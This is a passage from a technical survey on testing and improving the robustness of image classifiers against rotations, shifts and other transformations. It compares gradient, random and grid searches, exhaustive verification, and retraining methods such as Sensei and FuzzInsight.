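The sizes are based on human judgement because pixel distances can't be used to compare a shift with a change of brightness. The gradient searches in step 3 follow the slope with respect to the angle, shift, blur width or brightness, or, in the first family, with respect to each pixel. The researcher could use the coverage term that Harel-Canada and colleagues added to PGD. Setting its weight λ to zero removes coverage without changing the rest of the attack, which separates the effect of coverage from the effect of the gradient.

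Each possible cause would leave a different pattern in the results:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Type of transformation | Retraining repairs failures from its own family much better than failures from the others, at every size |
| Size of the change | Retraining on small changes fails against larger ones, even within the same family |
| Search method | Retraining on randomly found failures fails against gradient search, within the same family and at the same size |

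More than one pattern could appear, and the patterns could interact. For example, transformation type might matter only for large changes, because a slight blur and a slight change to individual pixels can produce nearly the same image.

This makes 48 sets of failed tests for each network, which is feasible for the small LeNets but requires a lot of compute for larger networks. The researcher should compare results within each network and repeat each retraining from several random starts, because two runs on the same images can produce different networks.

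To show that two kinds of retraining protect about equally well, the researcher must also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. With a margin of five percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the difference would have to lie between −5 and +5. An interval from −20 to +22 would also be non-significant, but it would not show whether the two kinds protect about equally well.

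## Gradient search and grid search over rotations and shifts

A rotation with interpolation has a usable gradient with respect to its angle, so a gradient attack can search over angles and shifts instead of pixel values. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared this attack with two gradient-free searches in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shift per image found more failures than 200 gradient steps.

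### The range and the results

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. This is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Every search had three numbers to choose, an angle and a shift along each axis:

- The gradient search starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each step is 1% of the permitted range.
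- The worst-of-ten search draws ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- The grid search tries 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, 775 combinations in all.

The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. A lower figure means that the search found more failures.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
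| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as a single random draw. Since it starts from a random draw, its 200 steps achieved almost nothing. Comparing it with the worst of ten random draws is a little unfair, because the gradient search had only one starting point. Ten gradient runs that each kept the worst image they passed through would find at least as many failures as their ten starting points. But each run needs 200 forward and backward passes, while a random draw needs one forward pass.

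The failures cluster in certain images. If every draw failed independently, ten draws would leave an accuracy of about 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, far below the 20.1% and 47.8% in the table. Some images are classified correctly at nearly every setting, while others fail at many settings, so random guessing is effective on the latter.

Many failures also require both a rotation and a shift. On MNIST, the grid search lowered accuracy to 71.0% with rotations alone and to 89.8% with shifts alone. Together, these two searches found failures on at most 38% of the digits, while the full grid found failures on 73%. At least 35% of the digits therefore failed only when they were both rotated and shifted. DeepHunter allows one affine transformation per lineage, so it can't produce those images.

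Engstrom and colleagues checked whether the networks failed because parts of the picture had left the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient search got stuck

Plots of the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift show many separate peaks, most of them low. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the slope gives no direction. Here is a made-up example for rotation alone:

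| Angle | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

A gradient search that starts at 4 degrees climbs to the peak at 10 degrees and stays there, because the loss falls on both sides. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the correct label a probability of 61%, so the search finds no failure. At 30 degrees the probability is 7%, so in a ten-class network another label must have a higher probability. Ten random angles between 0 and 30 degrees have an 84% chance of including one above 25.

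A pixel attack has the same problem in principle, but it can change hundreds or thousands of values independently. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached local maxima with similar loss from different starting points, so it mattered little which maximum it reached. A search over rotations and shifts can adjust only the angle and two shifts, so it has few ways to escape a low maximum.

The shape of the loss surface also depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with PGD, gradient search lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 33.2%, compared with 58.3% for one random draw. Training against pixel attacks may have smoothed the loss enough for its gradient to guide the search. Still, the worst of ten random draws lowered accuracy further, to 19.4%, and grid search lowered it to 6.0%.

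Interpolation has kinks at the unaltered image, so the separate effects of a small rotation and a small shift may not add up to their joint effect, as Bounja and Sakat (2026) show in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*. In the earlier row [10, 50, 70], a rotation that moves the content near the middle pixel 0.3 pixels to the right lowers that pixel's value by 12, and a shift that moves it 0.3 pixels to the left raises the value by 6. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 6, but the two movements cancel, so the pixel doesn't change if the program resamples the image only once.

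They tested a correction for this on 256 photographs with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent ImageNet classifier. Predicting whether a transformation would change the label by adding the separate effects gave an error rate of 11.97%, compared with 10.23% for the joint calculation. Measuring the response directly with small trial movements lowered the error rate to 10.00% but required more computation. The correction improves the estimate of the local slope, but it can't detect a higher maximum 20 degrees away.

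### Pixel-based training and moved images

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid on networks adversarially trained with PGD:

| Network | Unaltered | Rotations only | Shifts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 98.7% | 72.0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 80.2% | 21.0% | 59.0% | 6.0% |

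PGD training made the MNIST network much more vulnerable to shifts but did not change its resistance to rotations. On CIFAR-10 the effects were small, with accuracy improving in some cases and falling in others. The researchers conclude that resistance to pixel changes is largely independent of resistance to rotations and shifts. When they applied PGD on top of a rotation and shift, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

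The grid search gives stronger evidence than the DH-N result in the 2022 replication, because it covers the same known range for every network and doesn't depend on a random search. Its results support the replication's practical finding that gradient-based retraining doesn't fix failures on tilted and shifted images.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images worked better, raising grid accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised the three figures to 97.3%, 69.2% and 52.8%, and took about six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues then took a majority vote of the network's predictions on several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image. With training on a slightly wider range, this gave up to 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the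 best ImageNet result was 56%.

### Testing every distinct image

A grid can miss failures that lie between its points. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, the group behind DeepXplore, built a tool called VeriVis that leaves no gaps. An angle can take infinitely many values, but pixel positions are whole numbers, so many neighbouring angles produce exactly the same picture after rounding. VeriVis finds the angles at which the picture changes:

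1. Follow one pixel along its circular path around the centre of the image.
2. Compute every angle at which the path crosses the line halfway between two rows or two columns. The pixel's rounded position changes there.
3. Repeat this for all pixels, and sort the angles.
4. Run the network on the picture for each angle in the list.

For example, a pixel 100 columns to the right of the centre changes row three times between 0 and 2 degrees, at 0.29, 0.86 and 1.43 degrees. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has up to 95,496 angles between −2 and 2 degrees. (The paper's introduction gives this number for images of 299 by 299 pixels, but its table gives 225,552 for those.) Other transformations need far fewer runs. Brightness changes of up to 100 levels in either direction give about 200 pictures, and median blur gives four, one for each window size tested.

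If VeriVis finds no failure in the full list, it has proved that none exists for that image and range. It proved this for 28.5% of 100,000 ImageNet test photographs when testing the classifier MobileNet with median blur. For rotations, the proof covers only those that copy the nearest pixel. Interpolated rotations, such as those in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, produce many more distinct pictures.

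Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based method. They made this comparison only for brightness, so it isn't evidence about rotations. For a classifier, a violation is a brightness setting at which the label changes. In tests of six ImageNet classifiers on ten photographs, VeriVis found an average of 22 to 43 violations per photograph. A gradient search that stopped at its first failure would find one violation where VeriVis found 40, although both would show that the photograph was fragile. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many fragile photographs a gradient search misses.

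VeriVis also found thousands of failing rotations within 2 degrees, with averages over ten photographs ranging from about 8,800 per photograph for VGG-16 to 45,600 for Inception-v3. Compiling the full list took about 12 minutes per photograph on VGG-19. If the time grows in proportion to the range, covering 30 degrees in each direction would take about three hours.

### Small local movements

Gradients do find failures when each pixel can move separately. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel p its own horizontal and vertical displacement, Δuₚ and Δvₚ, and read the new values by bilinear interpolation. Their attack, stAdv, minimises

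L_adv + τ · L_flow

L_adv falls as the network comes closer to a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, and τ sets the balance between the terms. L_flow keeps the distortion smooth by adding up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels p and q:

L_flow = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

If all pixels move by the same amount, L_flow is zero, so the attack can shift the whole image without penalty. In the plotted examples, however, most of the movement was along the edges of a digit or on the main object.

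The attack produced the chosen label for at least 99.9% of images on three MNIST networks and at least 98.8% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Against networks adversarially trained on pixel attacks, it still succeeded on 28% to 50% of images. FGSM succeeded on at most 9% of MNIST images and 23% of CIFAR-10 images.

Xiao and colleagues also showed people 600 altered photographs beside their originals for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The study used ImageNet-style photographs, so it doesn't show that the distorted digits keep their labels.

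stAdv uses the same interpolation as Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search, so differentiability can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The number of free values is a better explanation, since stAdv can adjust 1,568 displacements in an MNIST image, while a rotation with a shift has only three values. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) draws a similar line when it describes rotation-translation attacks as tests of global spatial robustness, while stAdv looks for local weaknesses.

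### Training against pixel changes and movement together

A developer could try to train one network to resist both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data this is impossible. Their artificial task has two labels, +1 and −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The following numbers illustrate it:

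- The strong feature equals the label on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.02 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100.

A classifier can use either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones, and each gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A pixel attack that changes every feature by 0.04 moves the average of the sum from 200 to −200, which reduces the sum's accuracy to 2.3% but hardly affects the strong feature. A shift leaves the sum almost unchanged but moves the strong feature, so a classifier that uses the value at the original position gets a weak feature instead.

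If a shift can move the strong feature to N positions, every classifier has an average error over the two attacks of at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the last term shrinks as N grows. With shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis, N is 49. Real images are much more complicated, so the theorem doesn't prove that they have the same conflict.

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found a milder one. Tramèr and Boneh used the same range of rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues and a pixel limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 4 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10:

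| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, rotation and shift | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| On pixel attacks | 91.4% | 0.2% | 71.0% | about 9% |
| On rotations and shifts | 0% | 94.6% | 0% | about 83% |

Training on one kind of change gave almost no protection against the other. Networks trained on whichever attack was worse for each image scored 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could also choose either kind. If the two defenses did not conflict, the scores could have reached 91.4% and 71.0%. This gap of five to eight points is modest compared with the near-total failure of training on one kind alone.

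These networks were less robust when an attack combined rotations and shifts with pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's limits between the two kinds, for example by allowing half the usual rotation and shift together with half the usual pixel change. Accuracy fell to 62.6% on MNIST and 56.0% on CIFAR-10. DeepHunter can also combine rotations and shifts with changes in brightness, contrast or noise, which neither DH-D nor DH-N can do. Testing with the two variants separately would therefore miss some failures that the full tool can find.

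### Newer vision models

Newer models are still sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a realistic one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in models trained on very large image collections, such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, though such a change doesn't always alter the label. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured worst-case ImageNet accuracy for several vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. A model designed to handle shifts did better than standard ones under both shifted crops and fractional-pixel shifts.

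Models can appear much more robust when tested on a single, fixed rotation or shift. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), one rotation and one translation caused little or no loss of accuracy in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is consistent with the grid results, since Engstrom and colleagues also found far fewer failures with one random draw than with 775 combinations. Results also depend on the type of movement. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that DINOv2's score for dividing an image into objects fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a quarter turn, but only to 0.760 after a shift that wrapped the image around its edges. However, a quarter turn is far outside the 30-degree range.

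These studies compare models or movements rather than search methods. The closest recent test of gradient search is *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), which studies an aircraft landing system. The network YOLOv8-Pose finds the corners of a runway, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe rotated the camera image by up to 30 degrees and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. On 100 images, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, often did worse than random sampling.

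Theau and Ducoffe's gradient attack needed a differentiable substitute for the usual solver. The substitute had a similar median error (238 metres against 201), but its mean relative error was 58.6%, so some of its positions were far off. They attribute the attack's failure to the loss surface rather than to the solver. The result agrees with the older one, but it concerns position estimates and doesn't show how well gradient search would do on a recent classifier.

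The researchers had more success with GeoRobust, a search method from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023). GeoRobust divides the range of settings into boxes, tests one setting in each, and keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain the worst case. It therefore concentrates on promising areas without settling for the nearest local maximum of the error. In the landing system, it ruled out over 80% of the range within ten rounds. Its guarantee of eventually reaching the worst case assumes that the error changes at a limited rate. That assumption fails if the system suddenly switches from one detected runway to another, so they left out shifts.

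Formal verification can rule out failures without a search. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which calculates bounds on a network's output over a range of rotations, scalings, shears or translations. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere within those bounds, no setting in the range can cause a failure.

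## Retraining on transformed images with Sensei and FuzzInsight

Engstrom and colleagues trained their most robust networks on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image. They drew ten new combinations every time, without using earlier results. Gao, Saha and colleagues, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), replaced the random draws with a search that reuses its best results. Their tool, Sensei, runs during training. *FuzzInsight*, by Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, runs a modified DeepHunter on a trained network and then retrains the network on the failures.

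### How Sensei picks the hardest variant

Sensei starts from the two-level problem that Mądry and colleagues wrote down for adversarial training, but the inner maximum is over transformation settings instead of free pixel changes. With t(ρ, x) for the image x after transformations with settings ρ, the problem is

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of the maximum over permitted ρ of L(θ, t(ρ, x), y)

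Gao and colleagues avoid gradients for the inner part because the loss has so many local peaks over rotations and shifts. They use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of candidates, combines and alters them, and lets the best survive. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as a rotation of 12 degrees, a shift of 2 pixels and a shear of 0.05. The search runs alongside training, one round per epoch (a full pass over the training set):

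1. Train on the unaltered images in the first epoch, and draw a random population of candidates for each image.
2. In each later epoch, make ten new candidates per image, either by joining parts of two old ones or by changing one setting of an old one at random.
3. Discard any candidate with a setting outside the permitted range, and make another.
4. Apply each candidate to the original image and compute the network's loss.
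5. Train on the variant with the highest loss in place of the original image, and keep the best candidates for the next epoch.

Taking the first two values from (12°, 2, 0.05) and the third from (−20°, −3, 0.10) gives (12°, 2, 0.10). The network changes only a little between epochs, so settings that were hard in the last epoch are probably still hard and make good starting points.

Sensei always transforms the original image, so changes can't pile up as they do in a DeepHunter lineage. It can also rotate and shift the same image, which DeepHunter's limit of one affine step rules out. These are its six transformations:

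| Transformation | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | −30 to 30 degrees |
| Translation | Up to 10% of the image size |
| Shear | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Scaling | 0.9 to 1.1 times |
| Brightness | −32 to 32 levels |
| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 times |

Blur and noise are missing. Under the 2022 grouping, brightness and contrast are differentiable and the other four are not.

### Skipping the images that are already robust

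Ten candidates require ten extra forward passes per image in every epoch. A faster version, Sensei-SA, stops searching for variants of an image once the network handles it well. Gao and colleagues tried two rules for deciding when to stop. Under the first, Sensei-SA skips an image if the network correctly classifies it and all its current variants. Under the second, it skips the image if the loss on each of these is at most 0.001, so the network gives the correct label a probability of at least 99.9%. Sensei-SA keeps checking skipped images and resumes the search for any on which the network gets worse.

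The rule based on loss worked much better than the rule based on correct labels, with a robust accuracy (defined below) of 69.4% versus 49.4% on CIFAR-10. The label rule stops too early because a network can classify a variant correctly while giving the correct label a probability of only 51%. Even the loss rule needs a low threshold on some data. For one CIFAR-10 network, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 lowered robust accuracy from 67.6% to 51.7%.

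Compared with the worst-of-ten method, Sensei-SA cut training time by 25% on average and was still about 3 points more robust. It saved no time on a set of face photographs used for judging age and gender, where few images ever became easy enough to skip.

### Results on 15 networks

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five datasets, most of which contain small images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing) and IMDB (faces).

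They measured robust accuracy, which counts a test image as correct only if the network classifies every transformed version they try correctly. A network that gets 99 of 100 versions right for every image would therefore score 0%. They don't say how many versions they try per image.

The table compares Sensei with random augmentation, which trains on one random variant per image and epoch, and with worst-of-ten. The first set of tests used only rotation, translation and shear, and the second used all six transformations. The figures are averages over the networks for each dataset, calculated from the results for single networks:

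| Dataset | Three: random | Three: worst of ten | Three: Sensei | Six: random | Six: worst of ten | Six: Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 73.3% | 84.0% | 88.2% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% | 38.5% | 52.7% | 59.7% |
| IMDB | 71.6% | 76.9% | 81.8% | – | – | – |
| SVHN | 65.6% | 75.7% | 80.2% | 62.5% | 70.7% | 77.4% |

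Without augmentation, the networks averaged 4.8% on three transformations and 0.5% on six. Sensei beat worst-of-ten on all 15 networks, by an average of 5.5 percentage points and by up to 11.9. The largest gain was for one SVHN network with six transformations. The average covers 28 comparisons because the researchers left the faces out of the tests with six transformations.

Most of Sensei's improvement over random augmentation comes from trying ten variants of each image and keeping the one on which the classifier performs worst, which takes only a few lines of code. The genetic search accounts for a little under a third of the improvement.

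The results don't show which transformations Sensei repaired, because Gao and colleagues never tested them one at a time. On the 13 networks used in both tests, Sensei's average fell from 79.6% to 66.0% when they added scaling, brightness and contrast. The drop doesn't show that those three are especially harmful, since a test with more transformations gives every image more chances to fail.

The tests also used the same transformations and ranges as the training, although the test images were new. *DeepRepair* (2020) compared its own repair method with Sensei on 15 kinds of image damage. It reports a relative improvement of more than 500% over Sensei on glass blur, motion blur and zoom, which could mean a rise from 10% accuracy to over 60%. This comparison needs some caution because it comes from a competitor, but a weakness on blur would not be surprising, since Sensei never blurs images.

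### Retraining once, and coverage as a guide

Gao and colleagues also tried the usual order of work, in which a developer trains the network first and repairs it later. They gave this method the same number of variants to search, up to 1,000 per image, added the worst variant of each image to the training set, and trained for five more epochs. In a separate experiment, they let Sensei choose variants by neuron coverage instead of loss. All robust accuracies below are for three transformations:

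| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, no augmentation | Ordinary accuracy, Sensei | Robust accuracy, retrained once | Robust accuracy, Sensei | Robust accuracy, Sensei with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 96.7% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% | 89.5% | 68.2% | 79.7% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% | 69.9% |
| IMDB | 85.4% | 88.3% | 70.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% |
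| SVHN | 93.4% | 94.6% | 68.3% | 80.2% | 80.4% |

Retraining once did 10 to 27 points worse than Sensei, and on CIFAR-10 and IMDB it did worse than even random augmentation. One likely reason is that the batch was fixed before retraining. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sensei trains the network on a new variant of each image in almost every epoch, while retraining once uses one variant per image for five epochs.

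In Sensei, selecting variants by neuron coverage worked about as well as selecting them by loss on four datasets, but it was 3 points worse on GTSRB and made training 50% slower. It also beat random augmentation by 10 to 16 points, one of the better results for coverage in this field. This result seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that images which raise coverage are no better for retraining than images which don't. But all of their images were already failures, so they used coverage only to choose among failures, while Sensei uses it to pick a hard variant out of ten that may mostly be easy.

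### How FuzzInsight changes DeepHunter

FuzzInsight starts from every test image that the network classifies correctly, whereas earlier fuzzers used a random sample. The networks are LeNet-5 for MNIST, spatial transformer networks for SVHN and GTSRB, and VGG-16 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. All four are again fairly small networks that classify small images.

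The mutations imitate fog, rain, spatter, motion blur, zoom blur, sensor noise, and changes in brightness and contrast, all of which a car's camera might encounter. Vekariya and colleagues dropped DeepHunter's limits on pixel distance because these effects change the whole image. Even moderate fog can change most pixel values by more than 51 levels and still leave a traffic sign easy to read. The researchers did not report the share of valid mutants in the paper, but they published a validity assessment with their code.

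#### Spreading the turns over the starting images

DeepHunter's frequency rule favors starting images with many surviving mutants. To correct this bias, FuzzInsight uses equalized sampling, which counts turns per starting image instead of per mutant. Once a starting image and its descendants have had more than 100 turns, the fuzzer moves on to the next seed in the queue.

Averaged over the four datasets, 77.58% of starting images led to at least one failed test with equalized sampling, compared with 64.61% with DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% with TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's rule picks from six seeds at a time, five of which are the newest in the queue, so it seldom returns to the other starting images.

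Equalized sampling's advantage over DeepHunter's rule varied a lot between datasets. On GTSRB, equalized sampling used 83.10% of the starting images and DeepHunter's rule used 65.00%. On SVHN, equalized sampling used only slightly more, 48.82% compared with 48.10%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN images fail to raise coverage under any rule. The length of the run may also matter, because each run had 15,000 iterations. If each iteration uses one seed, no rule could reach more than 62% of SVHN's 24,166 starting images.

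The cap may not be the cause of the improvement. Under the same assumption, at most 150 starting images could use up 100 turns in a run, and setting the cap anywhere from 50 to 250 changed the result by only about one point. The printed algorithm also takes seeds in queue order, which spreads the turns more evenly than DeepHunter's random choice even without a cap.

#### Coverage from the final layer

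FuzzInsight compares three criteria that count neuron states (neuron coverage, k-multisection and boundary coverage) with four that use only the outputs of the network's final layer. For an image x, these outputs form a vector a(x), with one number per class. The four criteria measure how unusual a(x) is compared with the training images:

- Latent space class dispersion (LSCD) is the distance from a(x) to the average vector of the image's correct class.
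- Mahalanobis surprise coverage also measures distance from a class average, but it gives more weight to directions in which the class varies little. With μ for the average and Σ for the covariance matrix, it is (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ).
- Likelihood-based surprise coverage is −log of the estimated density of training vectors around a(x).
- Distance-based surprise coverage takes the distance to the nearest training vector of the predicted class, and divides it by the distance from that vector to the nearest one of another class.

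Suppose a class has mean (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. A seed at (1, 0) has an LSCD of 1 and a Mahalanobis score of 0.25. A mutant at (0, 0.9) has a lower LSCD of 0.9, so a fuzzer guided by LSCD drops it. But its Mahalanobis score is higher, at 0.81/0.25 = 3.24, so a fuzzer guided by the Mahalanobis score keeps it.

The example also shows an important change from DeepHunter. With these four criteria, FuzzInsight keeps a mutant if it scores higher than its parent, even if many earlier mutants have reached the same point. The search therefore moves away from what is typical of the class more than it looks for new behaviour, which often leads it toward another class and so toward a misclassification.

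#### Running times

Seven criteria, three ways of picking seeds and four datasets make 84 configurations. On a single consumer graphics card, a run guided by LSCD took about 128 minutes on average, compared with 148 minutes for likelihood-based surprise and 152 for the Mahalanobis version. Neuron coverage took almost 19 hours, and k-multisection coverage, with 1,500 sections per neuron, took 2 days and 4 hours.

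The gap in running time grows with the size of the network. Neuron coverage took 184 minutes on LeNet-5 and 2,406 on VGG-16, while LSCD took 112 and 126. Checking every neuron in every layer is bound to take longer than reading one final layer. But 2,406 minutes is almost ten seconds per iteration, which is slow for a simple threshold test, so a more efficient program might narrow the gap.

The criteria that take less compute did not lead to lower coverage. On CIFAR-100, the failed tests from runs guided by LSCD reached 79.83% k-multisection coverage, while those from runs guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.83%. This difference is hard to interpret because larger sets of images reach more sections, and the researchers don't report matching the sets' sizes.

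### FuzzInsight's retraining result

Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failed tests from one criterion and tested it on failed tests from other criteria. The table gives averages over the criteria:

| Dataset | Starting images | Failed tests | Accuracy on held-out failed tests, before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 163,327 | 2.66% | 89.44% | 86.78 |
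| SVHN | 24,166 | 261,509 | 7.12% | 68.63% | 61.51 |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 190,984 | 1.13% | 77.94% | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | 923,289 | 0.39% | 85.44% | 85.05 |

The mean gain is 77.53 points, and the mean loss of accuracy on the original test images is only 0.37 points. The starting accuracy on the failed tests should be zero, since a failed test is by definition an image the original network got wrong. The paper doesn't explain why it is slightly above zero.

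The held-out images were far from independent of the retraining images, because both sets came from the same transformations and the same starting images. The result therefore doesn't show whether a network retrained on fog and blur would cope with rotation. CIFAR-100 has about 125 failed tests per starting image, and equalized sampling drew on as many as 99.4% of the starting images. If the network trains on a foggy picture of a particular bus, the held-out set very likely contains the same bus in rain or slightly different fog.

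The accuracy on CIFAR-100 fits this. The retrained network correctly classified 85% of the mutants but only about 77% of the clean test images. This is partly because the mutants were made only from images that the original network had classified correctly, which are probably easier. Familiarity with the same images probably explains some of the remaining gap.

A test with different fuzzers would be harder to pass. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) ran such a test on agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and reward. Fine-tuning an agent on failures found by the fuzzer SeqDivFuzz improved its robustness against every fuzzer in the test, by 17.5% to 79.5%. But fine-tuning on failures found by CureFuzz lowered robustness against random testing by 47.8%. Image classifiers may behave differently, but FuzzInsight's experiment could not have detected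 such a loss.

All seven criteria led to similar gains after retraining, and the researchers conclude that the choice of criterion matters little. Random mutation with no criterion might have done just as well, but none of the 84 configurations ran without coverage feedback.

The rule for picking seeds mattered far more. With TensorFuzz's rule, retraining lowered accuracy on the original test images by 21.05 points on average and by 42.77 on CIFAR-100. Equalized sampling gained 6.65 points more than DeepHunter's rule on the held-out failures for CIFAR-100, but DeepHunter's rule was slightly better on SVHN.

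### Why ordinary accuracy fell in one study and not in the others

Yang and colleagues found a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images after retraining but don't report its size. If they used the Mann–Whitney test here too, the loss was probably larger than a fraction of a point.

The most important difference is where the retraining images came from. Yang and colleagues mutated training images and measured ordinary accuracy on separate test images. FuzzInsight mutated the test images, retrained the network on the mutants with their correct labels, and then measured ordinary accuracy on the original test images. Learning the correct label for forty foggy versions of a stop sign helps a network a lot in classifying the clear one, but Vekariya and colleagues call the original test set an independent benchmark because it played no direct part in retraining.

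This could also account for the large losses with TensorFuzz's rule, which used only about 10% of the starting images on CIFAR-100 and so helped the network with few of the test images. The researchers' explanation, that a narrow set of images leads to overfitting, is also consistent with these results. Mutating training images instead would distinguish between the two explanations.

The overlap can't explain the whole improvement. Accuracy on CIFAR-100's original test images rose by 3.42 percentage points, or 342 images. The network had misclassified 2,600 test images before retraining, and none of them served as a starting image. The retrained network must therefore have classified at least 342 of those correctly without training on mutants of them.

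The loss on GTSRB was also larger than the mean of 0.37 points, with accuracy falling by about 2 to 3 points from 99.69%. The network misclassified 38 of the 12,631 test signs before retraining and roughly 290 to 430 after.

Sensei's result is harder to dismiss, because Gao and colleagues transformed only training images. Ordinary accuracy still rose on four of their five datasets. Several differences from the 2022 study could explain this:

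- Sensei trains with a new variant of each image in nearly every epoch, so the network can't adapt too closely to one fixed batch.
- Its ranges are narrow. Brightness changes by at most 32 levels, and the changes to an image never accumulate.
- It uses no gradient attacks, while Yang and colleagues' finding covers retraining on both DeepHunter's and gradient-based images. In the earlier study by Yan and colleagues, PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy on all eight networks.
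- Its baseline had no augmentation at all, and mild augmentation often helps such a network. The CIFAR-10 networks started at an average of 88.0%, while Yang and colleagues' started at 91.7% to 92.8% and had less to gain.

Fashion-MNIST is the exception, where accuracy falls from 92.8% to 89.5%. Its clothes are nearly all upright and centred, so learning to recognise a tilted shirt doesn't help on the ordinary test images and may make similar classes harder to tell apart.
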